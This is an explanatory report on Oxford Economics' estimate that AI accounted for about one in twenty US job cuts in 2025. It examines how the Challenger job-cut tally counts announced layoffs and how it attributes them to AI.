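# Oxford Economics' estimate of AI's share of US job cuts in 2025

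## What Oxford Economics reported in January 2026

The claim that artificial intelligence accounted for about one in twenty US job cuts in 2025 comes from *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy*, a brief that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics issued on 7 January 2026. Since 2023 a growing number of large employers had named AI as a reason for cutting staff, which fed a fear that software was starting to replace office workers in bulk. The firm concluded that companies were not yet replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. One of its main pieces of evidence was the small share of job cuts that employers themselves attributed to AI.

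Oxford Economics took its counts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas rather than estimating the share with its own model. Challenger is a US outplacement company, which employers pay to help departing staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and stated reason. This count, the Challenger tally, has included "Artificial Intelligence" as a reason since 2023. An announced job cut is a position that an employer has publicly said it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has yet lost a job. An AI-attributed cut is one that Challenger files under "Artificial Intelligence", and the AI share is AI-attributed cuts divided by all announced job cuts in the same period.

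### The firm and the brief

Oxford Economics began in Oxford in 1981 as a commercial venture with the university's business college. It now has more than 450 economists and analysts, and it sells forecasts, research and advice to governments, central banks, financial institutions and companies. The firm says in *Consulting and Advisory* that it has more than 2,800 clients. It is a business, though journalists sometimes call it a think-tank. The people who use its work include finance, strategy and planning staff as well as economists.

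Clients who rely on the firm's forecasts of unemployment and productivity want to know whether AI is a reason to change them, which helps to explain the brief's purpose. In a closing line that appears in TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?*, the firm saw no "compelling evidence" for raising either forecast substantially in the near term. The brief supported that conclusion with the layoff count and with material on graduate unemployment, productivity and how many large companies use AI.

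The firm's website credits the brief to its Global macro service team and names no author. Journalists quoted Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, about it. According to a profile by Oxford Economics, May joined in April 2014, after more than six years at the consultancy Capital Economics and seven at the Bank of England, and has specialised in the eurozone and other advanced economies. May probably helped write the brief, because NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs* attributes to May a remark about firms dressing up layoffs as good news, and ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* quotes almost the same words from the brief. There may have been other authors, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* refers to "the authors".

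### The figures

On the day Oxford Economics published its report, Fortune's business editor, Lichtenberg (2026), reported in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* that employers had cited AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total. Employers had blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000. The 55,000 cuts made up more than three quarters of all those attributed to AI since 2023, so the category was growing fast from a low base.

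All of these can be compared with the tally current when the brief came out, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), released on 4 December.

| Figure reported from the brief | Challenger tally, January to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nearly 55,000 AI-attributed cuts | 54,694 |
| More than 75% of all AI-attributed cuts since 2023 | 54,694 of 71,683, or 76% |
| 245,000 cuts blamed on market and economic conditions | 245,086 |
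| 4.5% of the total | 54,694 of 1,170,821, or 4.7% |

The brief's numbers almost certainly came from Challenger, because they match its figures apart from a slight difference in the percentage. They don't depend on a forecast, a survey by Oxford Economics or an assumption about which jobs AI can do. If Challenger's staff recorded the wrong reason for a cut, or an employer gave a misleading one, the brief repeated the error. Oxford Economics' reputation as a forecaster is therefore no reason to trust the count more, though it may well be a reason to trust the interpretation.

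Market and economic conditions were the second most common reason for job cuts in Challenger's tally. The most common was the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, to which Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors. The total used to calculate the 4.5% share therefore includes government cuts, which were unusually high that year.

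Oxford Economics also compared the AI-attributed cuts with total US job losses. Lichtenberg reported from the brief that 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in a typical month. The AI-attributed cuts averaged about 5,000 a month. The larger figure is consistent with the official estimate of layoffs and discharges, which covers all workers whose employers ended their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put that estimate at 1.7 million for November 2025. The figure cannot have come from the Challenger tally, which recorded only 71,321 announced cuts that month.

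### The argument the figures served

Oxford Economics noted that few employers cited AI when they cut jobs, and that many more cited ordinary causes such as a weak economy. It thought the AI count was more likely to be too high than too low, because a company that has hired too many people or lost customers can please investors by presenting its layoffs as modernisation. It also argued that if AI were already doing the work of large numbers of people, output per worker should be growing faster, which in general it was not. The firm accepted that AI was eliminating some jobs in exposed sectors. It also allowed that companies might be trimming wages to pay for AI experiments, in which case AI spending would reduce headcount without any software taking over the work. It expected change to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", but treated a sharper shock as a risk for later years.

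*AI dystopia isn't just around the corner* (2026), Oxford Economics' follow-up of 19 March, again described the job losses attributed to AI as minimal compared with normal labour market movements. By August 2026, Challenger had recorded 112,000 AI-attributed cuts for that year, about twice the total for all of 2025, and in July AI was the most common stated reason for the fifth month running. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), a Financial Times article, reports these figures but still cites the January brief for the view that the evidence was "patchy". The one-in-twenty figure applies to 2025 and does not describe 2026.

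### What is public and what needs registration

The public page on Oxford Economics' website shows the brief's title, its date, a short introduction and four bullet points. The rest must be downloaded, and Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* marks its link to the brief as requiring registration. The public page gives the conclusion but no layoff figures. According to one bullet point, more employers are blaming AI, but traditional causes of layoffs remain "far more commonly cited". No open copy of the full text appears to be in circulation, so readers who have not registered depend on journalists for the figures, including the 55,000 and the 4.5%.

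Challenger publishes the job-cut counts, so readers can check them without the full text of the Oxford Economics report. They need the full text to check how Oxford Economics arrived at 4.5% instead of 4.7%, whether it warned readers about the limits of the tally, and which official series it used for the 1.5 million to 1.8 million figure.

No one can check what the firm said the 4.5% was a percentage of either, and press accounts differ. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes it as a share of reported job losses "in the Challenger data", which is close to right. ITPro describes it as a share of "overall losses". NewsNation correctly applies it to announced layoff plans, but for the full year instead of eleven months. TechRadar makes the broadest claim, that AI accounted for around one in twenty "US job losses".

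### Announced cuts, layoffs, unfilled jobs and employment

Announced job cuts are different from job losses. Suppose Harrow Freight, an invented company with 1,000 employees, announces in March that it will eliminate 100 positions over the next year because new software will handle invoicing and scheduling. Challenger would add 100 AI-attributed cuts to its March total, even though everyone at Harrow would still have a job at that point.

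Over the following twelve months Harrow dismisses 40 people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would count these completed layoffs under layoffs and discharges, which it defines as "involuntary separations initiated by the employer". It would count them when the people left, not when the managers made their announcement.

Another 35 employees quit or retire during the year, and Harrow does not replace them, which is called attrition. Their positions disappear just as the first 40 did, but the departures count in official statistics as quits or "other separations", which include retirements, and not as layoffs.

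Another 15 of the 100 positions were already vacant in March, and Harrow stops advertising them. Nobody leaves, though 15 people who might have found work there will have to look elsewhere. With the 35 positions lost through attrition, that makes 50 jobs left unfilled.

The last ten cuts never happen, because the software turns out to be bad at customs paperwork and the managers quietly keep the clerks who do it. Challenger's March total would still include those ten cuts.

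Meanwhile, Harrow opens a new depot and hires 60 drivers and loaders. It began the year with 1,000 employees, lost 40 through layoffs and 35 through attrition, and gained 60, so it ends with 985. In one year, the company has had 100 announced cuts, 40 layoffs, 50 unfilled jobs and a net fall in employment of 15. All four numbers are correct, and they would be the same if the managers had blamed the economy instead of the software.

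Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) notes that some of the reductions it counts are workers who will take early retirement or similar offers. The exchange operator CME Group cautions in its economic calendar notes that the Challenger figures do not separate cuts planned soon from cuts planned far ahead, or attrition from layoffs. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to lift their share price and did not carry out.

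The tally of announced cuts can also miss lost positions. If Harrow's managers had announced nothing in March and not replaced the 35 people who left, the company would have cut 35 positions without adding to the tally. An employer that needs fewer new recruits because it uses AI may never have a cut to announce.

Layoff figures alone are a poor guide to whether employment is falling. In November 2025, US employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million people but hired 5.1 million. In total, 5.1 million people left their jobs that month, most of whom quit, so hiring roughly offset departures. An AI share of 4.5% is compatible with rising, falling or flat employment because it doesn't account for hiring. Its denominator is the number of positions employers said they would eliminate, which excludes unannounced layoffs, so the 4.5% isn't the share of dismissed workers who lost their jobs to AI.

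## What counts as an announced job cut

The AI share is the number of job cuts attributed to AI divided by the total in the Challenger tally, so both numbers depend on what Challenger's staff decide to count. They publish detailed results for 30 industries, every state and 28 stated reasons, but very little about their method.

### The company and its tally

James E. Challenger founded Challenger, Gray & Christmas in Chicago in 1966. Employers pay for its outplacement services, so the companies whose announcements it counts are also its potential customers. The monthly report is good publicity for the firm, particularly as it usually comes out shortly before the government's employment figures.

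Challenger, Gray & Christmas's annual totals go back to 1989, with 111,285 cuts that year. The earliest years look rough. The 1992 total is exactly 500,000, which the firm marks with an asterisk but doesn't explain. The third and fourth quarters of 1992 are 151,849 and 151,850, the result of subtracting the first two quarters from 500,000 and halving the remainder. Someone evidently estimated the year's total and used it to fill in the missing quarters.

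The 2025 total of 1,206,374 was the seventh highest in the series and the highest since 2020, when employers announced 2.3 million cuts. These rankings are not adjusted for growth in the workforce. Econofact puts the US civilian labour force at about 146 million in 2003 and 170 million in 2025. Employers announced only slightly more cuts in 2003 than in 2025, but the cuts equalled roughly 0.85% of the labour force in 2003, compared with 0.71% in 2025.

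### From a company statement to a row in the table

In October 2025 Challenger counted 153,074 cuts. Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) named some of the employers behind that number: the parcel carrier UPS (48,000 cuts), Amazon (14,000) and the retailer Target (1,800). If Challenger counted all 48,000 UPS cuts that month, they made up almost a third of the national total.

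Someone at Challenger had to find the UPS announcement and decide how many job cuts to record. They also had to assign the cuts a month, an industry, a location and a reason, because the report has a table for each. The month is when the cuts were announced, and the reason determines whether they count as AI-attributed.

The report doesn't list employers, so readers can't look up how Challenger classified UPS. Its 48,000 cuts are most likely in Warehousing, which had 95,317 in 2025. Transportation, the more natural category for a delivery company, had only 19,855, too few to include them. Georgia's total rose from 18,590 in 2024 to 80,893 in 2025. UPS employs people all over the country, so much of that rise probably comes from counting cuts in other states at its Atlanta head office.

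### Sources, minimum size and double counting

Challenger does not disclose in its report where its staff find announcements, and two outside descriptions differ. In 2014 an analyst who writes the blog Statistical Ideas phoned one of the firm's leaders, then described the tally as company news compiled into a statistical table. CME Group says in the notes to its economic calendar that the tally is based on "mass layoff data from state departments of labor".

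CME's description points to WARN notices, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. According to LayoffAlert's *WARN Act Database*, employers with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice of plant closures and of mass layoffs affecting 50 or more workers. Employers send the notices to state agencies, many of which publish them. The notices are an obvious source for counting layoffs because they list the employer, the place and the number of layoffs.

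WARN notices cannot be Challenger's only source, because the law does not cover ordinary federal agencies, which made most of the government cuts in the 2025 tally. Challenger also counted 1,585,047 cuts in the first half of 2020, more than the notices can account for. LayoffAlert's five biggest months on record include March, April and May 2020, and their totals imply that notices in that half-year covered at most about 926,000 workers. Challenger's staff must also have used company statements or press reports, which fits the account in Statistical Ideas. How they weigh these sources is unknown.

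Challenger also doesn't state a minimum size. There appears to be none, or a tiny one, since the entire chemical industry had three announced cuts in December 2024 and Connecticut had five in December 2025. A small employer's cuts can therefore enter the tally, but Challenger's staff are less likely to come across them than cuts by Amazon. CME Group notes that the tally leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period. The 2025 count included cuts at government agencies and 28,729 at non-profit organisations, so it was broader than the tally of public companies described in an older handbook entry, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*.

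Double counting is a harder problem. Suppose a retailer tells investors in January that it will cut 5,000 jobs, sends WARN notices to eight states in March and confirms the final number in May. A careless compiler could count many of the same jobs three times. Challenger doesn't publish a rule for avoiding this, but academic researchers who collect announcements do describe theirs. Jung, for example, read each news item and dropped those referring to plans announced earlier (*Shareholder Value and Workforce Downsizing, 1981-2006*, Harvard dissertation, 2012). Challenger's staff probably do something similar, since the firm has compiled the count for decades and is unlikely to have missed the issue. But outsiders can't check how well they do it, and without a list of employers they can't repeat the count.

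### Early retirement and the District of Columbia

Challenger prints two rules, both in notes beneath tables. Under one, the tally includes some early retirements and similar departures, but Challenger gives no total for them. It lists 1,295 cuts in 2025 under "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts", but that category covers only cuts for which employers gave this as the reason. Cuts attributed to the economy can also include buyouts, so the number of people in the tally who chose to leave could be much higher.

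Challenger's other rule is to assign each cut to the site of the layoff or to the employer's headquarters, "as stated in announcement". If a company names the factory it is closing, the cuts count toward the factory's state, but a nationwide reduction announced from the head office may count entirely toward the head office's state.

Challenger recorded 303,778 job cuts in the District of Columbia in 2025, up from 35,113 the year before. That is a quarter of the national total, for a city of about 700,000 people, and very close to the 308,167 cuts Challenger recorded for government, most of them federal. Most federal employees work outside Washington, and many employees of agencies based there live or work in Maryland and Virginia. Yet Maryland's total rose only from 8,628 to 10,995, and Virginia's from 7,933 to 10,132. Challenger must have assigned most of the federal cuts to the capital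 because the agencies have their headquarters there.

This makes the state table a poor guide to where people lost work. It doesn't affect the national AI share, because moving a cut from Ohio to Washington leaves the total unchanged. But it would seriously distort an AI share calculated for a single state. The District's share would be close to zero whatever its private employers were doing, because federal cuts make up nearly all the cuts counted there.

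### Long plans, foreign jobs and reversals

Some announcements are difficult to turn into a number. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, said it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned the plan when reporting 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 in November 2025. Challenger published no separate figure for the company, but the most likely explanation for both jumps is that it counted many job cuts at Procter & Gamble.

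If there was such an entry, someone had to convert the percentages into jobs. The plan implies 2,000 to 3,000 cuts for every 10,000 people in product supply. Challenger doesn't say whether it uses the bottom, middle or top of such a range, or where it gets the size of the workforce.

The tally counts all of a plan's job cuts in the month the employer announces them, even those due in 2029. A multi-year plan can therefore make one month look much worse than it was for workers at the time, then add nothing to the tally in the years when most of the affected workers leave. This also distorts AI's share of the cuts. If an employer says in December that AI will let it cut 10,000 jobs over four years, all 10,000 count toward that year's AI-attributed cuts.

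Procter & Gamble also employs people in many countries. Challenger says it counts cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which specifies the location of the employer but not of the jobs. Companies often announce a single worldwide figure, and Challenger publishes no rule for removing the foreign jobs from it. None of its tables has a row for cuts abroad. Its staff may ask companies for the US portion or estimate it. If they don't, the US total includes some jobs in countries such as Poland or Mexico, and under the location rule those jobs would count toward the state where the company has its head office. The published figures don't show how large any such error is.

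Challenger's total normally appears to include cuts that employers announce and later abandon. Harrow Freight, the invented company from the previous section, kept ten clerks whose jobs it had said it would eliminate, and those ten stayed in the total. According to O'Reilly's handbook entry, Challenger does not revise figures it has already released, and the 2025 reports are consistent with that. The January to November totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025) are identical to those the firm printed a month later, and the twelve monthly figures add up to exactly 1,206,374.

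The DOGE cuts follow the same pattern. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) put their total for the year to date at 286,679. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) put it at 293,753, and it was unchanged at the end of the year. If any agency changed its plans or took people back that autumn, the total did not reflect it. The tally is best understood as a running total of the cuts employers have announced, which is not reduced when they change their plans.

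Some announced cuts, like Harrow's 15 vacant positions, don't affect a current employee. CME Group notes that announced cuts may also include openings that an employer had only planned.

### Whether announced cuts happen

How much this matters depends on how often employers make the job cuts they announce. Researchers have studied this by comparing national totals and by following individual companies.

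Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (February 2026) compared Challenger's quarterly totals with the official estimate of layoffs and discharges. It first adjusted the announcements for seasonal patterns, because Challenger doesn't. A chart of the two series was inconclusive, so the post used a Granger causality test, excluding the pandemic, to check whether past announcements help predict layoffs beyond what past layoffs already predict. They did, and the result was significant at the 1% level.

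That is good evidence that announcements help predict later layoffs, but it does not show that employers carried out the particular cuts they announced. When business worsens, some companies announce layoffs and many others dismiss people later without an announcement. This could produce the same result even if some of the announced cuts were never carried out. Statistical Ideas was more sceptical in 2014, finding that the tally gave no useful early warning and that weekly claims for unemployment benefit were a better guide. But that judgement was based on reading charts, so the formal test deserves more weight.

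Jung's dissertation provides more direct evidence. It matched newspaper and newswire announcements of permanent cuts with the total number of employees at each of 694 large US companies between 1984 and 2005. The analysis compared each company with itself over time and allowed for profits, acquisitions, sales of divisions and other influences. On average, an announcement led the workforce to shrink by about 4% in the first year and another 1% in the second.

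The size of the fall varied with executive pay and union membership. The first-year reduction was about 2% where chief executives received no stock options and about 7% where options made up 80% of their pay. Companies in industries with few union members kept cutting into the second year, while the second-year reduction faded in heavily unionised industries. Jung attributes these differences to executives with options gaining when cost savings raise the share price, and to unions resisting layoffs even after a company has announced them.

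Jung recorded whether a company had announced cuts but not how many jobs it had promised to cut, so the study can't be used to work out what fraction of announced cuts took place. Four per cent might be nearly everything a company had announced or half of it. The measure is also net of hiring, so a company that dismissed 1,000 people and recruited 1,000 others would appear not to have shrunk. The sample consists of large companies in a period that ended two decades before 2025, and it includes no federal agencies, which accounted for much of that year's total.

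Jung also cites a finding by the economists William Baumol, Alan Blinder and Edward Wolff that many companies that announced downsizing ended up with about as many employees as before, or more. The announced layoffs may still have taken place. The publisher's summary of their book, *Downsizing in America*, suggests that many companies in difficulty cut their workforces temporarily and expanded again when business improved.

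Peter Cappelli's remark about "phantom layoffs" has circulated widely alongside the Oxford Economics brief. Cappelli told Lichtenberg that announcing layoffs stopped lifting share prices "a few decades ago", when investors realised that companies weren't carrying them out. A longer interview in Fortune (2026) repeats that Cappelli had cited research on this, but neither article names a study, an author or a date. The finding by Baumol and colleagues is the closest match in the work discussed here, but it concerns the size of companies some time after an announcement and doesn't show that they never made the cuts.

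The remark's claim about the stock market is also doubtful as a general rule. *Managing the “Downside” of Downsizing* (Brauer and Vandepoele, 2024) summarises past studies as showing that share prices tend to fall in the short term around downsizing announcements. Jung calls the evidence mixed and gives examples of large gains, such as a 7% rise for Xerox on the day it announced 10,000 cuts. Some companies may well announce layoffs they don't intend to make, but there is no good estimate of how many do. The available evidence doesn't justify assuming that a large part of the 2025 tally is made up of cuts that companies never intended to make.

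### The 2025 total by industry

Four industries accounted for more than half of the cuts that Challenger recorded in 2025.

| Industry | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 38,375 | 308,167 | 25.5% |
| Technology | 133,988 | 154,445 | 12.8% |
| Warehousing | 22,874 | 95,317 | 7.9% |
| Retail | 41,686 | 92,989 | 7.7% |
| The other 26 industries | 524,435 | 555,456 | 46.0% |
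| Total | 761,358 | 1,206,374 | 100% |

Announced cuts rose by 58% from 2024, mostly because of increases in government, warehousing and retail. Cuts in the other 26 industries rose by a combined 6%. Government accounted for about three-fifths of the overall increase, and 279,445 of its 308,167 cuts came in the first three months of the year. Cuts in warehousing and retail more than doubled, which Challenger attributed partly to changing consumer habits. It also cited automation in warehousing and tariffs in retail.

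Technology had the most cuts of any private industry, though its total rose only 15%. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed the industry's cuts to both AI and years of overhiring. A single announcement can have both causes, but the table of reasons lists each cut under only one.

Challenger also had to correct a comparison in its report for November, which said that cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 were up 54% on the year before. Its staff had compared the 1,170,821 cuts through November 2025 with all twelve months of 2024. Removing December 2024 lowers the 2024 figure from 761,358 to 722,566 and raises the increase to 62%, as the firm acknowledged in its December report. By then the mistake had reached the press, including NewsNation's *Layoff announcements top 1.1 million, most since 2020 pandemic*. The correction did not change the count for 2025 or AI's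 share of it.

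## How a cut is assigned to artificial intelligence

Of the 28 reasons that Challenger, Gray & Christmas used for 2025, "Artificial Intelligence" had the sixth-highest number of cuts.

| Reason | Cuts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| DOGE Actions | 293,753 |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 253,206 |
| Closing | 191,480 |
| Restructuring | 133,611 |
| Cost-Cutting | 81,392 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 |
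| No Reason Provided | 21,918 |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 |
| The other 20 reasons | 155,959 |
| Total | 1,206,374 |

The 28 rows add up exactly to the year's total, which confirms that Challenger's staff put each cut in a single row. If they had counted a cut under every reason its employer gave, the rows would add up to more.

### How the choice of row changes the count

Suppose Calder Stores, an invented retailer, announces 1,000 job cuts. Its chief executive tells staff that sales have been weak, that the company is restructuring its head office, and that AI tools will let smaller teams do the work. The table has a row for each of these reasons. Adding Calder's cuts to the real figures for 2025 would give one of these results:

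| Row that Challenger's staff choose | Demand Downturn | Restructuring | Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Downturn | 10,802 | 133,611 | 54,836 |
| Restructuring | 9,802 | 134,611 | 54,836 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 9,802 | 133,611 | 55,836 |

The total rises by 1,000 in every case, but the AI count rises by 1,000 or not at all. Staff could also split the cuts between rows, and the table would still add up. Challenger doesn't say whether they ever do this. In Calder's case they would have to guess the proportions, because the chief executive didn't give any.

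The figures in the table count jobs, although Challenger's wording sometimes suggests that they count announcements. The firm says that employers have cited AI in "71,825 job cut announcements" since 2023. That must be the number of jobs, because the firm tracked only about 450 separate announcements in October 2025, a busy month, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million* (2025).

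### The AI category since 2023

Challenger first listed AI as a reason for job cuts in its report for May 2023 (Shin, 2023, *The A.I. job culling has already begun and 4,000 people lost work*). It attributed 3,900 cuts to AI that month, all in the technology industry. Fox Business calculated in *AI cost nearly 4,000 people in the U.S. their jobs, report says* that these made up 4.9% of the month's total.

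Challenger doesn't seem to have published its reasons for adding the category. The simplest explanation is that its staff add a row when employers start giving a new reason. They did this in 2025 with "EV Tax Credit Expiration", which was missing from the table in June and had 2,393 cuts by September. Employers were talking about AI by the spring of 2023, when IBM's chief executive said the company would pause hiring for jobs that AI might soon do. Tech Newsday's *Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports rise in AI-driven layoffs* describes Andy Challenger as shocked by how quickly AI had become a stated reason for cuts.

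For some time after that, employers rarely cited AI as a reason for job cuts. CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees* reports that the 2025 count of AI-attributed cuts was more than 12 times the 2023 count. That puts the 2023 total below 4,600, so Challenger must have recorded fewer than 700 such cuts in the last seven months of that year. The 2024 count must have been more than 12,000.

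### The wording Challenger requires

Challenger's reports for 2025 don't define the AI category. The best description is in a Bloomberg article, *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May* (Constantz, 2024). According to the article, Challenger's count included cuts made because AI had replaced tasks and cuts made to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. Dropbox, the file-storage company, fell into the second group. The article also discusses Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, both of which cut staff after AI products took business from them.

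An AI-attributed cut is therefore not necessarily a job that software now does. Dropbox wanted different employees, and Chegg had lost customers.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas came closer to stating a rule in August 2026, when it explained its category "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The firm uses this category when a company gives new technology as the main reason for layoffs and alludes to AI without directly tying it to the cuts. This implies that a cut belongs under "Artificial Intelligence" only if the employer directly ties it to AI.

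The firm's example was a hospital system whose cuts involved software from Datavant. Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, but the hospital system hadn't made clear which product it was using, so Challenger's staff chose "Technological Update (possibly AI)". They had evidently considered what the supplier sold as well as what the employer said. Two careful people could classify a case like this differently.

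Challenger does not define "Restructuring" or "Cost-Cutting". A company that replaces clerks with software is both restructuring and cutting costs, so either label would be accurate. If its managers mention only the new structure or the savings, Challenger will probably count the cuts under one of those headings and not under AI. The two categories totaled 215,003 cuts in 2025, almost four times as many as AI. The table doesn't show how many of those had some connection with AI.

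Challenger's "No Reason Provided" category should cover cuts that employers don't explain, but Challenger put none of the 106,874 cuts announced in November and December 2025 there. It seems unlikely that every employer gave a reason, so Challenger's staff probably inferred some from the circumstances or from press coverage, though Challenger doesn't say this in its reports.

### Seventy-five cuts in six months

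Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull in June* (2025) shows 75 job cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2025, and 20,000 attributed to technological update. Its table had no row for AI through May. The firm said that many companies categorised AI-related changes "more broadly".

Andy Challenger told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that companies were using the term "technological update" more than they had over the past decade, and that he suspected it concealed some AI job cuts. He said some employers avoided linking layoffs to AI because they "don't want press on it". He had made a similar argument to Constantz in early 2024, when he said the AI count was "certainly undercounting" because any company that mentioned AI got weeks of headlines.

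The 20,000 cuts are poor evidence for the suspicion, though it is plausible. On 1 May, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) listed 67,627 cuts under restructuring for the year to date. On 5 June, the firm's *May Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025) listed 62,015, of which 14,388 were new in May. That leaves 47,627 through April, exactly 20,000 fewer than the earlier report listed. Exactly 20,000 cuts had meanwhile appeared under technological update, none of them from May.

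Challenger's staff had almost certainly moved 20,000 cuts from one row to the other. The overall total through April stayed at 602,493, which fits the firm's practice of not revising its totals. But the firm evidently does sometimes revise the reasons. The June report didn't mention the change.

Because 20,000 is a round number, it may come from a single large announcement, probably UPS's. On 29 April UPS said it would cut 20,000 jobs (Ivanova, 2025, *UPS ditched Amazon to be more profitable*). Challenger most likely counts UPS under warehousing, which had 22,050 cuts that month, but it hasn't confirmed that the 20,000 figure refers to UPS.

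The UPS plan had several causes. According to Chicago Star Media's *UPS to cut 20,000 jobs, close 73 sites amid Amazon pullback*, the company was halving its business with Amazon, closing 73 buildings and adding automation at 400 facilities. Challenger's staff could reasonably have listed the cuts under "closing", "restructuring" or "technological update". If these were the 20,000 cuts listed under "possibly AI", UPS accounted for nearly all of that category in 2025, since Challenger added only 219 more cuts to it during the rest of the year.

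Andy Challenger may still have been right that employers were keeping quiet about AI, but the "technological update" category is a weak measure of hidden AI cuts. A company that wanted to avoid headlines would have little reason to cite a technological update, because people would ask whether the technology was AI, and it would do better to call the cuts a restructuring.

UPS also shows how one company's cuts can be listed under different reasons. In October 2025, when the press reported 48,000 cuts at UPS, Challenger's cost-cutting row had 50,437 cuts, up from 4,400 in September. No other row that month was large enough to include all of the UPS cuts. An Associated Press headline, cited by Rep. Foushee's office (2025), describes the 48,000 as a total for the year to date, so it probably included jobs from the April plan. Challenger may have counted some jobs twice, first under technological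 update and then under cost-cutting.

### The employers behind the 2025 count

Challenger does not publish which employers' cuts it attributes to AI, but its monthly reports narrow the possibilities, because subtracting one year-to-date figure from the next gives the number of AI-attributed cuts in each month. The table below lists these monthly figures alongside all technology cuts and the large announcements that fit best.

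| Month in 2025 | AI-attributed cuts | All technology cuts | Likely employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 75 | 1,498 | Unknown |
| July | 10,300 | 13,037 | Microsoft, Indeed and Glassdoor |
| August | 0 | 12,988 | None |
| September | 7,000 | 5,639 | Salesforce and others |
| October | 31,039 | 33,281 | Amazon and others |
| November | 6,280 | 12,377 | HP |
| December | 142 | 909 | Unknown |

More than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts came in October. In the big technology announcement that month, Amazon said it would cut 14,000 corporate jobs. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* mentions those cuts along with about 600 at Meta.

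At least some of Amazon's 14,000 cuts appear to be in the AI count. CBS News reports that 51,000 of the year's 55,000 AI-attributed cuts were in technology, which leaves about 4,000 in all other industries. So at least 27,000 of the 31,039 cuts attributed to AI in October must have been in technology. That industry had 33,281 cuts in total that month, so only about 6,300 could have had any other reason, which is fewer than Amazon's cuts alone.

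The test assumes that Challenger counted Amazon under technology. It almost certainly did, since warehousing was the only other industry with enough cuts that month, and UPS accounted for nearly all of them. Cuts in Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters, also rose from 8,936 in September to 40,108 in October.

Amazon's 14,000 cuts still account for less than half of October's AI count. Chegg, which blamed the "new realities of AI" for cutting 45% of its workforce that month, is too small to make up the difference. Challenger's staff may have used a higher figure for Amazon. The company announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026, for a total of 30,000, and an entry of that size would account for nearly all of October's count. This is a guess that nothing Challenger has published confirms or rules out.

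The same arithmetic suggests that the July count includes Microsoft's layoffs. Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025) reports that the company was laying off about 9,000 people worldwide. Indeed and Glassdoor, job-search companies both owned by Recruit Holdings, announced roughly 1,300 cuts. The total, 10,300, is exactly the number of July cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull Ends* (2025) attributes to AI. If these are the right employers, Challenger included Microsoft's entire worldwide figure in a tally of US job cuts.

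In September the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer-support jobs, according to The Irish Times. Those cuts also pass the test if Challenger counted them that month. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) gives 7,000 AI-attributed cuts and 5,639 technology cuts, so at least 1,361 of the AI-attributed cuts came from employers in other industries, and no one has publicly identified those employers.

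It is less clear whether Challenger attributed HP's cuts to AI. In November the computer maker said it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs worldwide as part of a plan to raise productivity with AI. That wording fits the AI category well, but there were enough other technology cuts that month that Challenger could have put HP's in another category. If Challenger did attribute them to AI and used the top of the range, HP made up almost all of November's AI count.

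Even if Amazon is counted at 14,000 and HP at the bottom of its range, the employers named in the table account for about 32,300 cuts, or 59% of the year's AI count. If Amazon's entry was 30,000, they account for nearly 90%. The count therefore depends heavily on how Challenger's staff classified a few very large announcements, and it indicates little about how many employers were citing AI.

### Whether employers' language changed after June

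Cuts attributed to AI rose from 75 in six months to 10,300 in July, which makes it look as if employers had suddenly become willing to name AI. Some did so openly. Recruit's chief executive told employees that "AI is changing the world" and that the company had to adapt. Recruit also told HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, that the cuts were linked to building a better experience for job seekers and employers "using AI".

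But companies had said similar things earlier in the year. In February, Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, announced about 1,750 job cuts, and its chief executive cited demand for AI. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, cut about 500 jobs before the summer, and its chief executive wrote of "AI reshaping every industry". Challenger attributed only 75 cuts to AI in the first half, so neither announcement can be in that count. Its staff either missed them or listed them under other reasons.

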